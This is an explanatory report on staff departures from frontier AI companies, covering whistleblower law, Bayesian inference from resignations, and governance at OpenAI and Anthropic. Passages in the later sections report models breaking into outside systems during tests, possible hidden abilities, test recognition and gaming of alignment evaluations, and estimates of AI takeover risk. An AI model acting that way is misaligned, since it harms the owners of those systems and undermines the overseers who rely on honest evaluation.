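In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch object that the law leaves the job of warning the state about dangers to the wrong people, employees who may lose their jobs over it. A company must publish its general assessment of catastrophic risk, but need not tell the state about a specific danger before harm occurs. Legislators also removed protection for outside evaluators at the last minute, so confidentiality agreements can still keep them from speaking out. Ganz and Koch think California could fix some of this by requiring more detailed risk reports from companies.

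According to The Information, OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did endorse one such bill, SB 53, shortly before it passed. SB 53 largely meets the objection because it protects only reports made to managers and public authorities.

### The federal proposals

A bipartisan group of six senators led by Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, on 15 May 2025. The bill is partly a response to restrictive exit agreements, which discourage reports to Congress and the government, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Senator Coons's office, 2025).

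The bill is broader than SB 53 in the ways that matter most to departing staff. It would cover former employees and independent contractors, and protect reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of casualties. Companies could not use a contract to take these rights away. A whistleblower who won a case could get their job back, with double back pay and interest.

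Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want several changes. The bill protects someone who reports a danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it, so an employer could cite almost any response as a defence. It does not protect public disclosure, even when other channels have failed. It also leaves unclear whether cancelling someone's shares, the threat Kokotajlo faced, counts as retaliation. A company could still put an unenforceable clause in a contract and rely on employees not knowing they could ignore it.

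The bill has not become law. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December, and much of the argument was about chip exports (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If neither measure passes before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to start again.

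The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, also included whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues judge these useful but incomplete, since they leave out unpaid outside testers and don't clearly cover the loss of shares. Obernolte and Trahan have since split the draft into separate bills.

One of these, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken California's law. Trahan's office said the act would "federalize" state laws on frontier safety (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By late November, Trahan was rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict.

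### The European Union's rules

The European Union (EU) has the broadest protection of the three. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors, former workers, and colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. It also protects public disclosure in some circumstances, for example when the authorities have not acted in time or the public faces imminent danger. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, and the EU's AI Office opened a channel for reports in November 2025.

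| | SB 53 (California) | S. 1792 (not passed) | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger reportable without a breach of law | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Any substantial and specific danger, if the company failed to respond appropriately | None specified for AI; reports concern breaches of the AI Act |
| Former staff | Not mentioned | Covered | Covered |
| Contractors | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
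| Public statements | Not explicitly protected | Not protected | Protected in some circumstances |

Ganz and Koch suggest that Americans might take their concerns to Europe if no expert authority exists at home. The EU could then investigate the company, but an employee in San Francisco would struggle to use European law against an employer who dismissed her there.

### Do insiders trust these channels?

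Ganz and Koch report that every respondent to an AI Whistleblower Initiative survey of frontier company employees chose "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" when asked how confident they were that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

They give no sample size, so the 100% means little. If ten randomly chosen employees all agreed, up to about a quarter of their colleagues could still disagree, at the usual 95% confidence level. With a hundred employees, that figure would fall to about 3%. The respondents were probably not a random sample, since people worried about whistleblowing are more likely to answer a whistleblowing group's questions. The initiative now runs an anonymous survey with Coventry University, open to staff at six companies, and plans to publish a report.

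*Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* suggests, based on interviews, that many current and former insiders did not know, understand or trust their own company's reporting system.

### Polite and silent goodbyes

A polite goodbye from someone who left OpenAI before late May 2024 is very weak evidence of their reasons, because they could have lost their vested shares for criticizing the company. Sutskever published a warm farewell on 14 May, but it is not publicly known whether he signed the agreement not to criticize OpenAI.

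Later farewell statements are somewhat more informative, but people still have reasons to be polite. They may want to sell shares in the next tender offer, keep their friends or work with the same people again. Senior executives may also have negotiated their own severance terms. OpenAI's release of former staff from non-disparagement agreements excluded mutual ones, so an executive could still be bound by one without outsiders knowing.

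Suppose that 30 of every 100 people who leave have a serious complaint about safety, and that 10 of them say so publicly. The other 90 leave politely, and 20 of those, or 22%, have a complaint. A polite goodbye therefore lowers the chance that someone has a complaint only from 30% to 22%. If a contract silenced all 30, everyone would leave politely and the chance would stay at 30%.

A specific denial is better evidence than silence or praise. When Schulman left OpenAI in August 2024, he wrote that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason. A non-disparagement clause would have forbidden him to complain, but it would not have required this denial.

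When departing staff don't mention a dispute, there may still have been one. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *New York Times* article of 29 September about a dispute at OpenAI. According to the newspaper, staff had warned that the company supervised its model tests too loosely, and executives had dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. Four leaders of safety or ethics work had left that summer without public criticism. There is no public evidence that any of them gave those warnings, but outsiders could not have learned of the dispute from their departures.

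Some people say more later, when they have less to lose or a court requires them to answer. When Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, she called her years there an extraordinary privilege. She criticized Altman in 2026, when she testified in Musk's lawsuit.

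## What can an outsider infer from a departure?

A departure is evidence that a company neglects safety only if departures like it are more likely at a neglectful company than at a careful one. Most departures are weak evidence, because people leave both kinds of company for better pay, new projects or their health. A specific complaint from someone who took part in safety decisions is much stronger evidence.

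### The likelihood ratio

Here, a company neglects safety if it gives the work too little time, money or authority to deal with the risks it knows about. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a particular departure at a company that neglects safety, divided by its probability at a company that doesn't. If 18% of companies that neglect safety and 6% of those that don't would lose a safety researcher in the same way in a given year, the ratio is 3. A departure with a ratio of 1 isn't evidence either way, and one with a ratio below 1 is evidence against neglect.

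An outsider also needs a starting estimate of how likely neglect is, called the prior. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds of neglect after the departure = odds of neglect before it × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A prior of 30% gives odds of 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43. If a researcher resigns with public criticism and the likelihood ratio is 3, the odds rise to 1.29, which is a probability of 56%. If she leaves on friendly terms and the likelihood ratio is 1.1, the odds rise to 0.47 and the probability to 32%.

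| Probability of neglect before | After a friendly exit (ratio 1.1) | After a critical resignation (ratio 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% |
| 30% | 32% | 56% |
| 60% | 62% | 82% |

Nobody has measured these ratios for AI companies, so the figures only illustrate the method. But they show why an investor and a campaigner can read the same resignation letter, agree on its strength as evidence, and still reach opposite conclusions.

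### Counting several departures

Two critical resignations with a ratio of 3 each would have a combined ratio of 9 if they were independent, and would raise a 30% prior probability of neglect to 79%. Resignations at one company are seldom independent, so the ratio for the second should be how much more likely it is at a neglectful company than at a careful one, given that the first has happened. Suppose a close colleague of the first person would also resign 60% of the time at a neglectful company and 50% of the time at a careful one. The second resignation then has a ratio of 1.2, and raises the probability of neglect only from 56% after the first resignation to 61%.

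Many of the departures since 2024 came in linked groups. Leike resigned within hours of Sutskever, OpenAI's sales executives left within days of each other, and seven xAI co-founders left within weeks of the same merger. An outsider should treat each group as close to one event.

Public criticism can spread in the same way. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi credits Coxon with tipping a "preference cascade", in which people reveal opinions they had kept to themselves once they see others do so. Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI three weeks after Coxon's post, wrote that he agreed with other recent leavers. An outsider can therefore learn little from the timing of his exit, but more from his reasons, because his job and his complaint both differed from Coxon's. He had led the writing of the safety report on Astra and, according to thezvi, was much less concerned with extinction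 than with everyday failures of care.

Companies with more staff also have more resignations. Suppose that in a year each safety employee has a 0.5% chance of resigning with a public warning at a careful company and a 1.5% chance at a neglectful one. With 20 such employees, the chance of at least one warning is about 10% at the careful company and 26% at the neglectful one, or 2.7 times as high. With 400 employees, the chances are 87% and nearly 100%, so the neglectful company's is only about 1.15 times as high. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from news that "another researcher" has quit a very large company unless they know how many people could have quit.

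The number of public warnings can be reassuring even when the press has reported two alarming resignations. A neglectful company with 400 safety employees would average six resignations with public warnings a year, and a careful one would average two. If exactly two people resigned with warnings in a year, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.16, which would lower a 30% prior probability that the company is neglectful to about 6%.

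### Costly signals

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers could tell able applicants from less able ones when all of them claim to be able. In his example, a less able worker is worth 1 to an employer and an able one is worth 2. Education doesn't make either of them more productive, but each unit of it costs the less able worker 1 and the able worker only 0.5.

Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker would spend 1.5 on that education to gain 1 in pay, so she doesn't study. An able worker would spend only 0.75 for the same gain, so she does. Employers can now tell the two apart, even though the schooling taught nobody anything useful. Any threshold between 1 and 2 would work. *Signaling and Screening* (2009), a set of London School of Economics lecture notes, gives the general condition that the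 signal must cost less for people who have more of the hidden quality.

When someone resigns with a warning, outsiders can't directly observe whether she is sincere. The shares she gives up are worth the same either way. But a sincere person benefits from no longer contributing to work she thinks is dangerous, while an insincere person would need some other reward, such as attention or investors for a new company.

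The size of the sacrifice depends on who makes it. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth, while an early founder might hardly notice losing the same sum. People who expect their employer to fail also think they are giving up less than their shares' current value.

A sacrifice, as in Coxon's case, is evidence that a person is sincere but not that she is right, which limits how high the ratio can go. Suppose that 60% of safety researchers at a neglectful company think it neglects safety. At a careful company 20% think so too, because people disagree about how much care is enough. At both companies, 10% of those who think so resign with a public warning, and so do 1% of the others, out of a grudge or for attention. The chance that a given researcher does this is 6.4% at the neglectful company and 2.8% at the careful one, a ratio of 2.3. If a warning required such a sacrifice that only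 believers gave one, the ratio would be 6% to 2%, or 3, and a larger sacrifice could not raise it further.

Companies can send costly signals too. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints an exchange between Amodei and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who had listed Anthropic's actions that seemed at odds with its warnings, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and a revised safety policy that dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei replied with examples of decisions that had cost Anthropic money. The company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. He thought the delay had used up much of a lead of several months. He also said that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons blocked so much legitimate work that competitors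 used them as a selling point.

The delay to Mythos fits Spence's condition fairly well, since a company that cared only about revenue would have lost as much by waiting but valued the result less. One could still suggest other motives, as Amodei acknowledged, and thezvi thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several of these cases.

### Which features matter most?

The table ranks six features of a departure by how much they should change the likelihood ratio. The order is a judgment, since nobody has tested it on AI companies.

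| Feature | Raises the ratio | Lowers it or leaves it near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, checkable claims | Names a decision, event or figure that others can confirm or deny | General unease |
| Access to safety decisions | Ran tests, wrote safety reports or argued over releases | Worked on something unrelated |
| Agreement from colleagues who stay | Several confirm the claim under their own names | Colleagues with the same access dispute it |
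| Money given up | A large share of the person's wealth | Everything had already vested |
| Destination | Lower-paid work outside the industry | A much better offer from a rival |
| Successor | None, and the company seems surprised | Named in advance |

Specific claims come first because the leaver's motives stop mattering once somebody has checked the claim. They also meet Spence's condition, since a false claim about a particular meeting or test result is easier to expose than a vague one, and therefore riskier for a liar. Leike's complaint about computing power, for example, was specific enough for journalists to investigate, and their reporting supported it. A lack of detail is weaker evidence against a leaver's concerns, because confidentiality agreements often forbid giving details.

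Access makes a person's belief more likely to be right. In the example above, if 80% of researchers with good access would recognise neglect where it existed and only 10% would see it where it didn't, the ratio for a sincere warning would rise from 3 to 8. That is a reason to give more weight to Robinson than to Coxon, who had hardly begun safety research.

Hubinger's and Marks's replies to Coxon are the best example of agreement from colleagues who stay. But colleagues often have the same friends, read the same arguments and chose the company for the same reasons, so agreement among four of them is weaker evidence than agreement among four strangers.

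A move to a lower-paid job mostly rules out pay as the explanation, but not exhaustion, boredom or many other reasons. A move to a rival's safety team is harder to interpret. It suggests that the person thinks the new employer is better in some way, but this might be its pay, computing power or managers.

The lack of a named successor is the weakest of the six. It may mean that the exit surprised the company, or only that recruiting takes time. If the post stays empty for many months, the vacancy is evidence of how much the company values the work, whatever the last person's reasons for leaving.

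### Resignations as warnings at other companies

Economists have been able to study whether departures from company boards are a warning sign, because there are thousands of cases and a public record of what happened next. *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015) covers 7,154 departures of independent directors from 2,282 American companies between 1999 and 2010. Independent directors are board members who don't work for the company as managers, and most of them leave because they reach retirement age.

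The economists first separated those routine exits from surprising ones. They estimated each director's chance of staying another year from the director's age, other jobs, committee seats and attendance, and from the company's recent performance. They counted a departure as a surprise if the chance of staying had been above 75%. About 30% of departures were surprises.

They then looked for four kinds of trouble over the next twelve months, including acquisitions that investors received badly. The table gives the results for the other three and for all four together.

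| Event in the next twelve months | Usual frequency | Increase after a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Company corrects its accounts because of irregularities | 1.57% | 0.4 percentage points |
| Shareholders sue for securities fraud | 3.78% | 0.9 points |
| Share price falls exceptionally far in one month | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
| Any of the four | 18.8% | 3.1 to 3.3 points |

Expected departures predicted none of this. After surprise departures, the companies' shares also underperformed those of companies that had lost no independent director by roughly 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a month over the following year.

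An increase from 18.8% to about 22% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.2, which would raise a prior of 30% to 34%. The corrections and lawsuits rose more, by about a quarter, but they are so rare that more than 95% of companies would have had no correction of this kind in the year after a surprise departure, and more than 95% would have had no fraud suit.

The directors may have left because they expected trouble, or losing them may have caused it. To find out which, Fahlenbrach and colleagues compared these exits with the deaths of 124 directors, which also leave an unexpected gap but reveal nothing about what the director knew. Deaths did not lead to worse profits, more corrections or more lawsuits, so the other directors probably left because they expected trouble. Deaths did lead to more exceptional falls in the share price, however, and with so few deaths a modest effect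 on the other outcomes would be easy to miss.

In a subsample of 361 director departures that coincided with no other company news, only two of the directors who left unexpectedly cited a disagreement with management. Most gave no reason or a personal one, such as having too many commitments. Investors still partly recognized that something was wrong, and the shares fell by 0.4% to 0.7% around the announcement. A polite departure can therefore be a weak sign of trouble if nothing else explains it.

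American rules make an auditor's resignation easier to interpret. A listed company that loses its auditor must disclose any recent disagreement over its accounts and ask the auditor for a letter stating whether it accepts the company's version. Finance chiefs must personally certify the accounts, so one who doubts the figures cannot simply keep quiet and stay. A finance chief's exit is therefore probably more informative than a director's, although the company doesn't have to explain it. Robinson's position was a little like a finance chief's, since he was responsible for OpenAI's public reports on how safe its models were. But no comparable rule requires an AI company to say why its head of safety left.

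The board study applies only partly to AI companies. Directors work part-time and depend on managers for much of their information, whereas safety staff run the tests themselves, so their exits could be better warnings. But rivals rarely offer directors millions of dollars to switch boards. The hiring market makes surprise exits much more common among AI researchers, which lowers the ratio.

The trouble that followed the directors' exits also became public within a year, in court filings and corrected accounts. Neglect of safety may stay hidden for years, or until an accident. So an outsider can use the same method of setting aside exits with an ordinary explanation, such as a closed project or shares that have just vested, but not the ratio of 1.2.

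### Testing the four readings

The 2024 departures from OpenAI make the strongest case that a company neglected safety. Pay or growth would explain exits from any department, but not why people on safety teams in particular made the same checkable complaints about computing power and restrictions on publishing. The case is weaker than the number of departures suggests, because many of these people worked together and not all of them complained.

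If a fight over control caused a group of departures, they should come soon after a decision by the company's leaders and include people both in and outside safety roles. The departures that followed xAI's merger with SpaceX fit this pattern best, though the money from the merger could also explain them.

Thinking Machines Lab fits the market explanation most clearly, because its departing founding staff went mostly to richer employers. If a researcher would have accepted the same offer whatever her employer's attitude to safety, her exit has a likelihood ratio close to 1. An outsider who learns about the offer should then return to their earlier estimate of neglect, but not go below it, because neglectful companies also lose people to better offers.

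Growth explains executives' departures better than researchers'. The strongest example is OpenAI's changes in commercial leadership before a stock market listing, since the person who builds a sales team isn't always the one the company wants to run it later. Such departures are about as likely at a company that is careful about safety as at one that neglects it.

### Low turnover

Low turnover is only weak evidence that a company is careful about safety, even if neglect drives people away. Suppose 70% of careful companies and 50% of neglectful ones have low turnover. Seeing low turnover would then reduce a 30% estimated probability of neglect to 23%. Large unvested equity holdings would keep people at both kinds of company. If 80% of careful companies and 75% of neglectful ones then had low turnover, the estimate would fall only to 29%.

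Committed staff may also stay because they think the work is dangerous. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which Hubinger posted under the username evhub, is adapted from a document he wrote for colleagues at Anthropic. He thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but remained "very worried about alignment in the future". Ten months later he publicly agreed with Coxon but did not resign. A company whose staff all think as he does could have an attrition rate close to zero even though they expect a serious risk of catastrophe.

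The same reasoning applies to people who join. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He was speaking for himself, but he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its Safety and Security Committee. His membership suggests he thinks he can do some good there, but it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI's current safeguards are adequate.

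Anthropic's low turnover is therefore better evidence that its staff prefer it to the alternatives than that its models are safe. Their reasons for preferring it may also differ. thezvi found a much greater sense of responsibility among Anthropic's technical staff than at other labs, but also met employees who assumed they would muddle through because Anthropic was better run than its competitors.

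### Direct evidence

An outsider can learn more about whether a company's models are dangerous from its risk reports than from its departures. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report that raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists ways this rating could be wrong. For example, models might have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

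Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities and less because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

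The likelihood ratio applies to reviews too. Suppose METR would agree with a "low" rating 90% of the time when it was correct and 45% of the time when the true risk was higher. Its agreement would then halve the odds that the risk was higher, lowering a 30% probability to 18%. If better methods led METR to agree with a mistaken rating only 10% of the time, the probability would fall to about 5%. METR's doubts about its methods therefore matter as much as its verdict. The verdict also applied to the models as of July, and its main support, the models' limited ability, weakens with each new model.

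METR's independence was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review. It did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions before publication.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's accompanying study of how fast Anthropic's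 research was moving. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details could help others go faster, ETV Bharat reported. Mother Jones points out that METR depends on the company's cooperation, which is a reason for caution that doesn't apply to someone who has resigned.

Reviews can still find things nobody had noticed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of model tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. It found a fourth only in August, while assembling records to share with METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million records, had a model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. A resigning employee might have known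 about one of these incidents but could hardly have established how many there were.

But Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks people are talking about auditing companies before the science is ready to support it.

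Departing staff can describe whether managers acted on test results and how much pressure there was to release, which the scores themselves don't show. A reviewer who sees only a company's written report has little way of learning this, but one with access to internal records could check a leaver's account. For example, if METR had been able to see how OpenAI allocated its computing power in 2024, it could have determined within days whether Leike's team received its promised 20%.

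## How do departures affect a company's safety work and governance?

Departures have affected who controls frontier AI companies more visibly than how safe their models are. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff overturned a board decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's founders now keep control of their company only while enough of them stay. Harm to safety work is harder to detect, because outsiders cannot compare a company's tests before and after someone leaves. A departure could harm this work by removing knowledge, leaving an influential post empty, ending a commitment that one person championed, or prompting others to leave.

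### Lost knowledge

Much of what safety researchers know is not written down. Evaluators learn by experience which tests a model tends to recognise as tests, which strange results usually come from software bugs and which managers take warnings seriously. When an evaluator leaves, her successor can read the old reports but has to learn the rest again.

No AI company has published figures on how such departures affect its work. In the clearest example, which comes from product work, xAI reportedly paused Macrohard, its project to automate office jobs, when Pohlen left. OpenAI lost its main technical contact with METR when it dismissed Korbak around the start of October 2026. It signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later, but outsiders can't tell whether their work together became slower or shallower.

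People can easily mistake an earlier fault for an effect of a departure. GPT-5.6 came out in the week that Heidecke's exit became public, but he had been in charge of safety systems while OpenAI built it, so his absence cannot explain that model's worrying behaviour. Any effect would appear in later models, and would be hard to isolate because OpenAI would have trained them under other leaders and with other methods.

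Automation may be changing how much one person's departure matters. Anthropic tells investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). If so, each departing researcher accounts for a smaller share of the work. But Anthropic also warns that it could lose sight of its own operations as it relies more on Claude. The people who can still spot mistakes in a model's research would then matter more, and losing several at once could be serious.

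When safety researchers move to a rival, the field keeps their skills. Leike, Schulman and Vallone all went from OpenAI to Anthropic and took general methods for studying models with them. Their knowledge of OpenAI's unreleased models was much less useful there, and confidentiality agreements forbade them to share it. Such moves also leave safety researchers less evenly spread among the companies that train powerful models. If a researcher leaves a team of ten for a team of 100, the total stays the same, but the first team shrinks by 10% and the second grows by 1%.

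### Empty posts

Some safety posts influence releases, and while one is empty there may be nobody with the standing to object. OpenAI had no permanent head of preparedness between the spring of 2025, when Quiñonero Candela gave up the job, and early 2026. It released GPT-5 during that period.

OpenAI's written procedure kept working in at least one case. In July 2025 the company released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and chose to treat it as highly capable in biology under the Preparedness Framework, a rating that required extra safeguards. OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra while Jain was only the interim head of safety systems, so a temporary appointment need not stop a company from holding a model back.

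Outsiders have no record of how often the person in a post objected to a release and how often the company went ahead anyway. Without one, they can't tell whether a vacancy removes a real obstacle to releases or one that managers could always ignore.

A departure can also help a company if a better leader replaces an ineffective one. No public example exists among safety leaders, because nobody has reported how well any of them did the job. The nearest commercial example is OpenAI's replacement of its revenue chief, which is too recent to judge.

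### Commitments without a sponsor

A company's internal promises often depend on the people who argued for them. When OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, nobody was left to claim the computing power the company had promised it. But OpenAI was already failing to keep that promise before Leike and Sutskever resigned, so their departures don't fully explain the failure.

Companies also drop commitments without losing anyone. Anthropic removed its unilateral promises to slow down or stop from its safety policy while all seven of its founders were still there.

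Published commitments are harder to drop unnoticed. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. A new head of safety could still weaken the framework, but the public would see the change. The law does not cover informal promises of computing power or testing time, and outsiders rarely hear of these until somebody complains.

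### Exits that cause more exits

Departures from AI companies often come in groups, as Zoph's and Jumper's did. A leader's exit may lead others to leave because they wanted to work for that person, or the whole group may be reacting to the same event.

How many further resignations each one causes matters a great deal to an employer. If each causes an average of 0.2 more, ten people who leave for their own reasons lead to 12.5 departures in all (10 ÷ (1 − 0.2)). If each causes 0.5 more, the total is 20. Nobody has estimated this average for an AI company. Doing so would require the dates on which people decided to leave, which usually fall weeks or months before the public announcements.

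### Turnover and performance elsewhere

Researchers have studied how staff turnover relates to performance in many other industries. A 2013 meta-analysis by Tae-Youn Park and Jason Shaw pooled 110 independent samples from earlier studies and found a correlation of −0.15 between an organisation's turnover and its performance. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and squaring this one shows that turnover and performance share about 2% of their variation. A second meta-analysis that year, by Julie Hancock and colleagues, found a correlation of only −0.03.

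Park and Shaw also separated departures by reason. The correlation was −0.15 for resignations and −0.17 for layoffs, but only −0.01 for dismissals of individuals. This fits the idea that replacing a weak employee harms an organisation about as much as it helps.

These correlations can't show that turnover harms performance, because people also leave organisations that are already failing. Economists have avoided this problem by studying deaths, as the study of company directors did.

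*Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide, 2022) studied nearly 1,500 Norwegian entrepreneurs who died, comparing their startups before and after the death with similar ones whose founders lived. At the larger startups, the death left sales about 60% lower on average than they would otherwise have been. Small startups were more likely to close altogether. An earlier draft found that employment fell by about 17% and that survival rates two years after the death were about 20 percentage points lower.

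Being older gave startups only limited protection. Those more than eight years old also suffered a large and lasting fall in sales, according to Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*. Becker and Hvide also tested whether any sudden change of leader would have done the same damage, and concluded that the founders themselves had been especially important to their companies. Records of millions of American startups also show that when a member of the founding team died early, the company was smaller, less productive and less likely to survive. The effects lasted at least ten years, even though companies could hire replacements.

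The closest parallel to a research team losing its leader comes from universities. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 leading academic scientists who died suddenly and young. Their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. If the head of a safety team had 20 close collaborators and the same effect applied, the company would lose the equivalent of 1 to 1.6 researchers' work each year, in addition to the leader's own.

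A later study of 452 eminent biomedical scientists found that after one died, collaborators published less in that scientist's field, but outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become influential. A dominant researcher can apparently keep newcomers out. A safety team that had relied on one leader's approach might therefore gain new ideas when that leader left, even as colleagues' output fell.

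A company probably loses more knowledge when someone dies than when they resign, because someone who resigns can hand over work and answer questions afterwards. But someone who resigns may take that knowledge to a competitor. Most of the startups in these studies were also much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI, where a founder has hundreds of capable colleagues. The 60% figure is therefore a poor forecast for a frontier company, though it suggests that Thinking Machines Lab's loss of four founders is more serious than its 14% attrition rate implies.

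### November 2023

The departures that most affected OpenAI were threatened but never happened. On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Brockman, whom the board had removed as its chair, resigned that day, and three senior researchers then resigned too.

OpenAI's directors had clear legal authority. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that they had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. Altman had helped design the structure that gave them this freedom. Investors could not vote them out.

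On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group. The same day, OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

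By late Tuesday the board had agreed to bring Altman back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him, Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board, and the fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined. A law firm's review later concluded that the dismissal had followed a breakdown of trust and had not been about the safety of OpenAI's products.

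Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to resign credible because it left them with much less to lose by leaving. An engineer who resigns normally gives up unvested shares and leaves her colleagues behind, but OpenAI's staff could move together. Their OpenAI shares would also have lost most of their value if their colleagues left, so they had little reason to stay to protect them. As more employees signed the letter threatening to resign, the others had less to lose by signing too.

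It isn't clear how many employees would really have left for Microsoft. *Business Insider* later reported that many had no wish to work there. They also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because investors were about to buy staff shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion. But the directors could not test the threat without risking the company, since they would have had little left to control if the staff had gone.

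Safety researchers could hardly use the same tactic. If Kokotajlo's later figure of about 30 people working on AGI safety is roughly right, they made up about 4% of the staff in November 2023, and OpenAI could have kept training models without them. A mass threat to leave works for whatever most employees want, and most employees at a fast-growing company own shares that gain from growth. The outcome also drove out some of the people most worried about safety. Kokotajlo, for example, said the change of directors convinced him to resign.

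### Could it happen at Anthropic?

On the weekend after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. Time reports that he told them it couldn't. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had no power to remove the chief executive or any other employee. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought the structure made the company more stable but that a similar crisis was still possible.

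The reassurance was stronger in December 2023 than it is now, because the trust then elected only one of Anthropic's five directors. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes that directors appointed by the trust have been a majority of the board since 14 April 2026. The trust still cannot dismiss Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The directors it elects could, since boards appoint and remove chief executives. Anthropic's board could therefore now dismiss its chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and its staff could threaten to leave in response.

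Anthropic's founders have legal voting power that Altman lacked. Their joint share gives them 50.1% of the votes when shareholders elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. Each founder also has 1.6% of the total votes through individual holdings, according to Financial Express, so the seven together have about 61%. Thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The employees' part in this comes from a special class of shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely according to how much stock they have pledged to charity.

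### If five of the seven founders left

Each Anthropic founder in the holding company has one vote, and a majority decides how to vote their joint share. As founders leave, fewer people are needed for a majority. This assumes that founders who leave Anthropic also leave the holding company.

| Founders remaining | Votes needed to direct the joint share |
|---|---|
| 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 |
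| 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2, and a 90-day count begins |

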